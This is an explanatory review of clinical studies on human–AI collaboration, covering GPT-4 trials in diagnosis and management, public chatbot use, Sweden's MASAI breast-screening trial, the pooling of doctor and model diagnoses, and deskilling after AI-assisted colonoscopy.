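Researchers studying diagnosis can often avoid the missing outcomes that complicate court studies by using past patients whose conditions are known. They can give the same cases to doctors, to an AI and to doctors using the AI. Screening is harder to study because only people whom doctors call back have further tests, so researchers have to wait to see who falls ill later.

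### Doctors using GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 50 American doctors in late 2023. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The doctors with GPT-4 could consult it at any point, ask it anything and ignore its answers.

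For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored these answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval −4 to 8 points). When a researcher gave the cases directly to GPT-4, the median was 92%.

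The size of GPT-4's lead is uncertain because its score comes from just three attempts at each of the six cases. The 95% interval for its advantage over doctors working without it runs from 2 to 30 points. The marking may also have helped GPT-4, because a wrong finding scored the same as a blank. A model that filled in every box lost nothing by guessing, while doctors spending about nine minutes on a case may have left some boxes empty.

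Goh and colleagues think the doctors may have gained so little because of how they prompted GPT-4. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, but the doctors had no training, and 7 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used a language model at most once before. Doctors who used such models more than once a month gained an estimated five points from GPT-4, while the others gained nothing. This fits the explanation, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-4 should diagnose patients alone, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts, so it did not have to interview anyone or decide what to examine.

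The same group's trial on patient management had a better result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) asked 92 doctors what they would do next in five cases. The best choice could depend on the patient's wishes or on whether the patient was likely to return for a scan. Expert panels had listed all the answers they considered reasonable, so even a good doctor would earn only some of the points.

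| | Diagnosis trial (median score) | Management trial (mean score) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |

The management trial shows augmentation, since doctors using GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it after adjustment (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). It does not show complementarity, although the interval for doctors with GPT-4 compared with GPT-4 alone, −9.0 to 7.2 points, is wide enough to include a sizeable gain or loss. Doctors using GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh and colleagues suggest that conversing with GPT-4 made the doctors stop and consider the patient's circumstances. They also acknowledge that wrong answers were not penalised, so these doctors may have scored better just by writing more.

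The management trial also contained diagnostic questions, and doctors gained 12.1 points on these, which suggests GPT-4's benefit is not limited to treatment. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, lists the tasks, the available information, the scoring and how doctors interacted with the model as possible reasons for the different results.

Wrong advice was still a problem with a system more recent than GPT-4. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors used an AI agent either while working out a diagnosis or after reaching one. The agent helped most with diseases that have an incidence below one in 100,000, on which unaided doctors did worst. But doctors sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for the agent's wrong one. Training doctors in AI literacy may not prevent this.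 *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors who had received such training.

### Members of the public using chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested people with much less medical knowledge. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Participants imagined having the symptoms described in a written scenario. They then chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

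When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The models did not improve people's performance on either measure, because people without a model did about as well at choosing the level of care and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

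The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added symptoms later in just 7 of those 16. Many people then left a relevant suggestion out of their final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose from the suggestions hardly better than someone picking at random.

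Some of the difference between the models and their users may come from the scoring, because an answer needed only one relevant condition to count as correct, and a longer list is more likely to include one. But the main problem is that a chatbot depends on its user for information, so its accuracy with a complete scenario overstates how much it can help someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter. This problem does not arise when a radiologist and an AI look at the same X-ray.

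Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results for each scenario poorly predicted those of real people. The three chatbots date from 2024, and the researchers expect newer ones to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. They think a chatbot for patients will need to ask for missing information, as a doctor does.

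### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a more structured way of working, on real patients. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. AI-supported screening had four steps:

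1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. The AI also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images, but the marks stayed hidden until a radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading.
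4. The radiologists cleared the woman, called her back for tests or sent a difficult case to a meeting, where two radiologists decided together. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they had instructions to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the final results, which add interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one.

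| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and called back almost the same number of healthy women. It also reports "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference of 11 interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening did not make interval cancers much more common. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, 1.18, was just below the researchers' limit of 1.20.

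Because assignment was random, each group should have had about the same number of women with breast cancer. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Chance aside, this suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early could save lives if they would have become dangerous later, but some might never have caused harm. Either way, they raise the sensitivity figure, because it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%.

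Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which often grow slowly. These are reassuring signs, but as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI had no group in which the AI alone decided whom to call back, so it shows augmentation and saved labour but cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. In another Swedish study, led by Karin Dembrower and described by the radiology news site AuntMinnie, AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists, as did AI with one radiologist. The radiologists in that study did not know the AI's result when they read the images, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

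### Pooling the diagnoses of doctors and language models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used a formula to combine diagnoses from doctors and language models. They used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on cases and then see the correct answer. Doctors had already submitted 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses, without seeing any AI output. The researchers asked each of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for its five most likely diagnoses in each case.

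Software first used a standard medical vocabulary to match different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then received one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy on a separate fifth of the cases. All the doctors shared one weight, because many had judged too few cases to have their own. The researchers then added up each diagnosis's points to produce the final ranking.

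Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is pneumonia, one model's is heart failure and another's is asthma, but all three rank a blood clot in the lung second. With equal weights, the clot gets 3 × ½ = 1.5 points and each of the other diagnoses gets one, so the clot comes first in the pooled ranking although none of the three put it first. A rule that only chose among the three first answers could not have picked the clot. Pooling works when right answers tend to coincide and wrong ones are scattered over many diseases.

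A doctor and a language model together were more accurate than either alone, even though four of the five models outperformed the average doctor. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual doctors listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually in first place. When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models that were both wrong.

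Larger groups of doctors added more, with pools of five listing the correct diagnosis in 55% to 65% of the cases that a model had missed. But people's errors can overlap, which limits how much a majority vote improves accuracy. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI were right 67.8% of the time individually and 70.5% by majority vote. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right 75.6% of the time.

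Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in practice. Editors chose the cases partly for their educational value, so easy and common ones were probably scarce. Individual doctors left the correct diagnosis off their lists 49% of the time. The benefit of adding doctors was smallest for the best model, so it may be smaller still with today's models. Nobody has yet tested whether seeing a pooled ranking would improve the treating doctor's decision.

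### What separates the successes from the failures

| Combination | Did people judge independently? | Who or what settled disagreements? | Accuracy of people and AI alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors diagnosing with GPT-4 | Not required | The doctor | 74% and 92% | No clear gain |
| Doctors managing patients with GPT-4 | Not required | The doctor | 35.7% and 43.7% | Augmentation |
| Public using chatbots | Not required | The participant | AI far ahead at naming conditions | No augmentation |
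| MASAI | Partly: risk score visible, marks hidden at first | Radiologists, following a protocol | AI alone not tested | Augmentation with less labour |
| Pooled diagnoses | Yes | A formula | Most models ahead of the average doctor | Complementarity |

The studies differ in several ways, so the table cannot show which difference mattered most. Having clinicians judge independently first is not enough by itself. In four of the seven clinical data sets described earlier, clinicians answered first, but their final answers were still less accurate than the AI's because they decided for themselves when to change their minds.

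The experiment with 227 radiologists allows a closer comparison because the people and the AI were the same. Statistically combining their judgements with the AI's predictions would have done better than showing them the predictions. A formula can use a doctor's knowledge without relying on the doctor to judge when the AI is wrong. *Beyond AI advice* compares the two approaches on other tasks and also favours combining independent judgements.

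But the formulas have had an easier test, because Zöller and colleagues and CoDoC's developers worked with answers that doctors had already given. If doctors knew that a formula would merge their answers with an AI's, they might put in less effort or exaggerate their confidence. MASAI tested its procedure in everyday use. Its radiologists kept the final decision, but the protocol determined how many of them read each image, when the AI's marks appeared and what to do about the highest scores.

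A large accuracy gap between people and an algorithm makes complementarity harder to achieve, but it doesn't explain how much people gain from assistance. Doctors in the management trial closed nearly all of an eight-point gap, while those in the diagnosis trial closed only two points of an 18-point gap.

Whether a study looks successful also depends on the comparison used. AI-supported screening in MASAI did better than standard practice, as did the doctors who used GPT-4 to manage patients, but neither study demonstrated complementarity. For a screening programme that is short of radiologists, saving about 48,000 readings while finding more cancers is valuable even if the AI alone would have been just as accurate. But a hospital considering whether to let an AI read some mammograms alone needs a comparison with the AI alone, which MASAI did not include.

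### Whether relying on AI weakens unaided skill

These results all describe people's skills at one point in time. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, their judgements will later add less when combined with the AI's. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) studied whether this happens among 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies.

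The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the endoscopists performed without AI, some before it was introduced and some after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, The Decoder reports. All the procedures took place between September 2021 and March 2022, according to ICT&health's *AI “assistance” during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills*, so any loss of skill happened within months. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News that they had not expected such a large fall, which occurred at several centres and among most of the endoscopists, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

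The evidence that AI caused the fall is weak. If about half of the colonoscopies came from each period, the six-point difference has a margin of error of about 4.5 points from chance alone. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and those who had a colonoscopy without AI after its introduction may have had fewer adenomas to find. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research because it comes from a single before-and-after study.

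Patients may still be better off while the AI is switched on. Sánchez cites a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A loss of skill matters when the AI is unavailable or wrong, or when a formula uses the doctor's independent answer. It can also make the AI look more useful than it is. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients without AI and 36% with it. If their unaided rate later falls to 22% and their rate with AI stays the same, the measured augmentation grows from 8 points to 14, even though patients examined with AI do no better than before.

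AI may have the opposite effect when people use it to learn. In *Tool and Trainer?*, participants who had AI only during training later caught 74.7% of the cancers without it, compared with 70.6% for those who had AI only while making their diagnoses. According to The Decoder, experts recommend that doctors who already use AI every day regularly practice without it and have their performance monitored. Those unaided cases would also show hospitals what their doctors can currently add.
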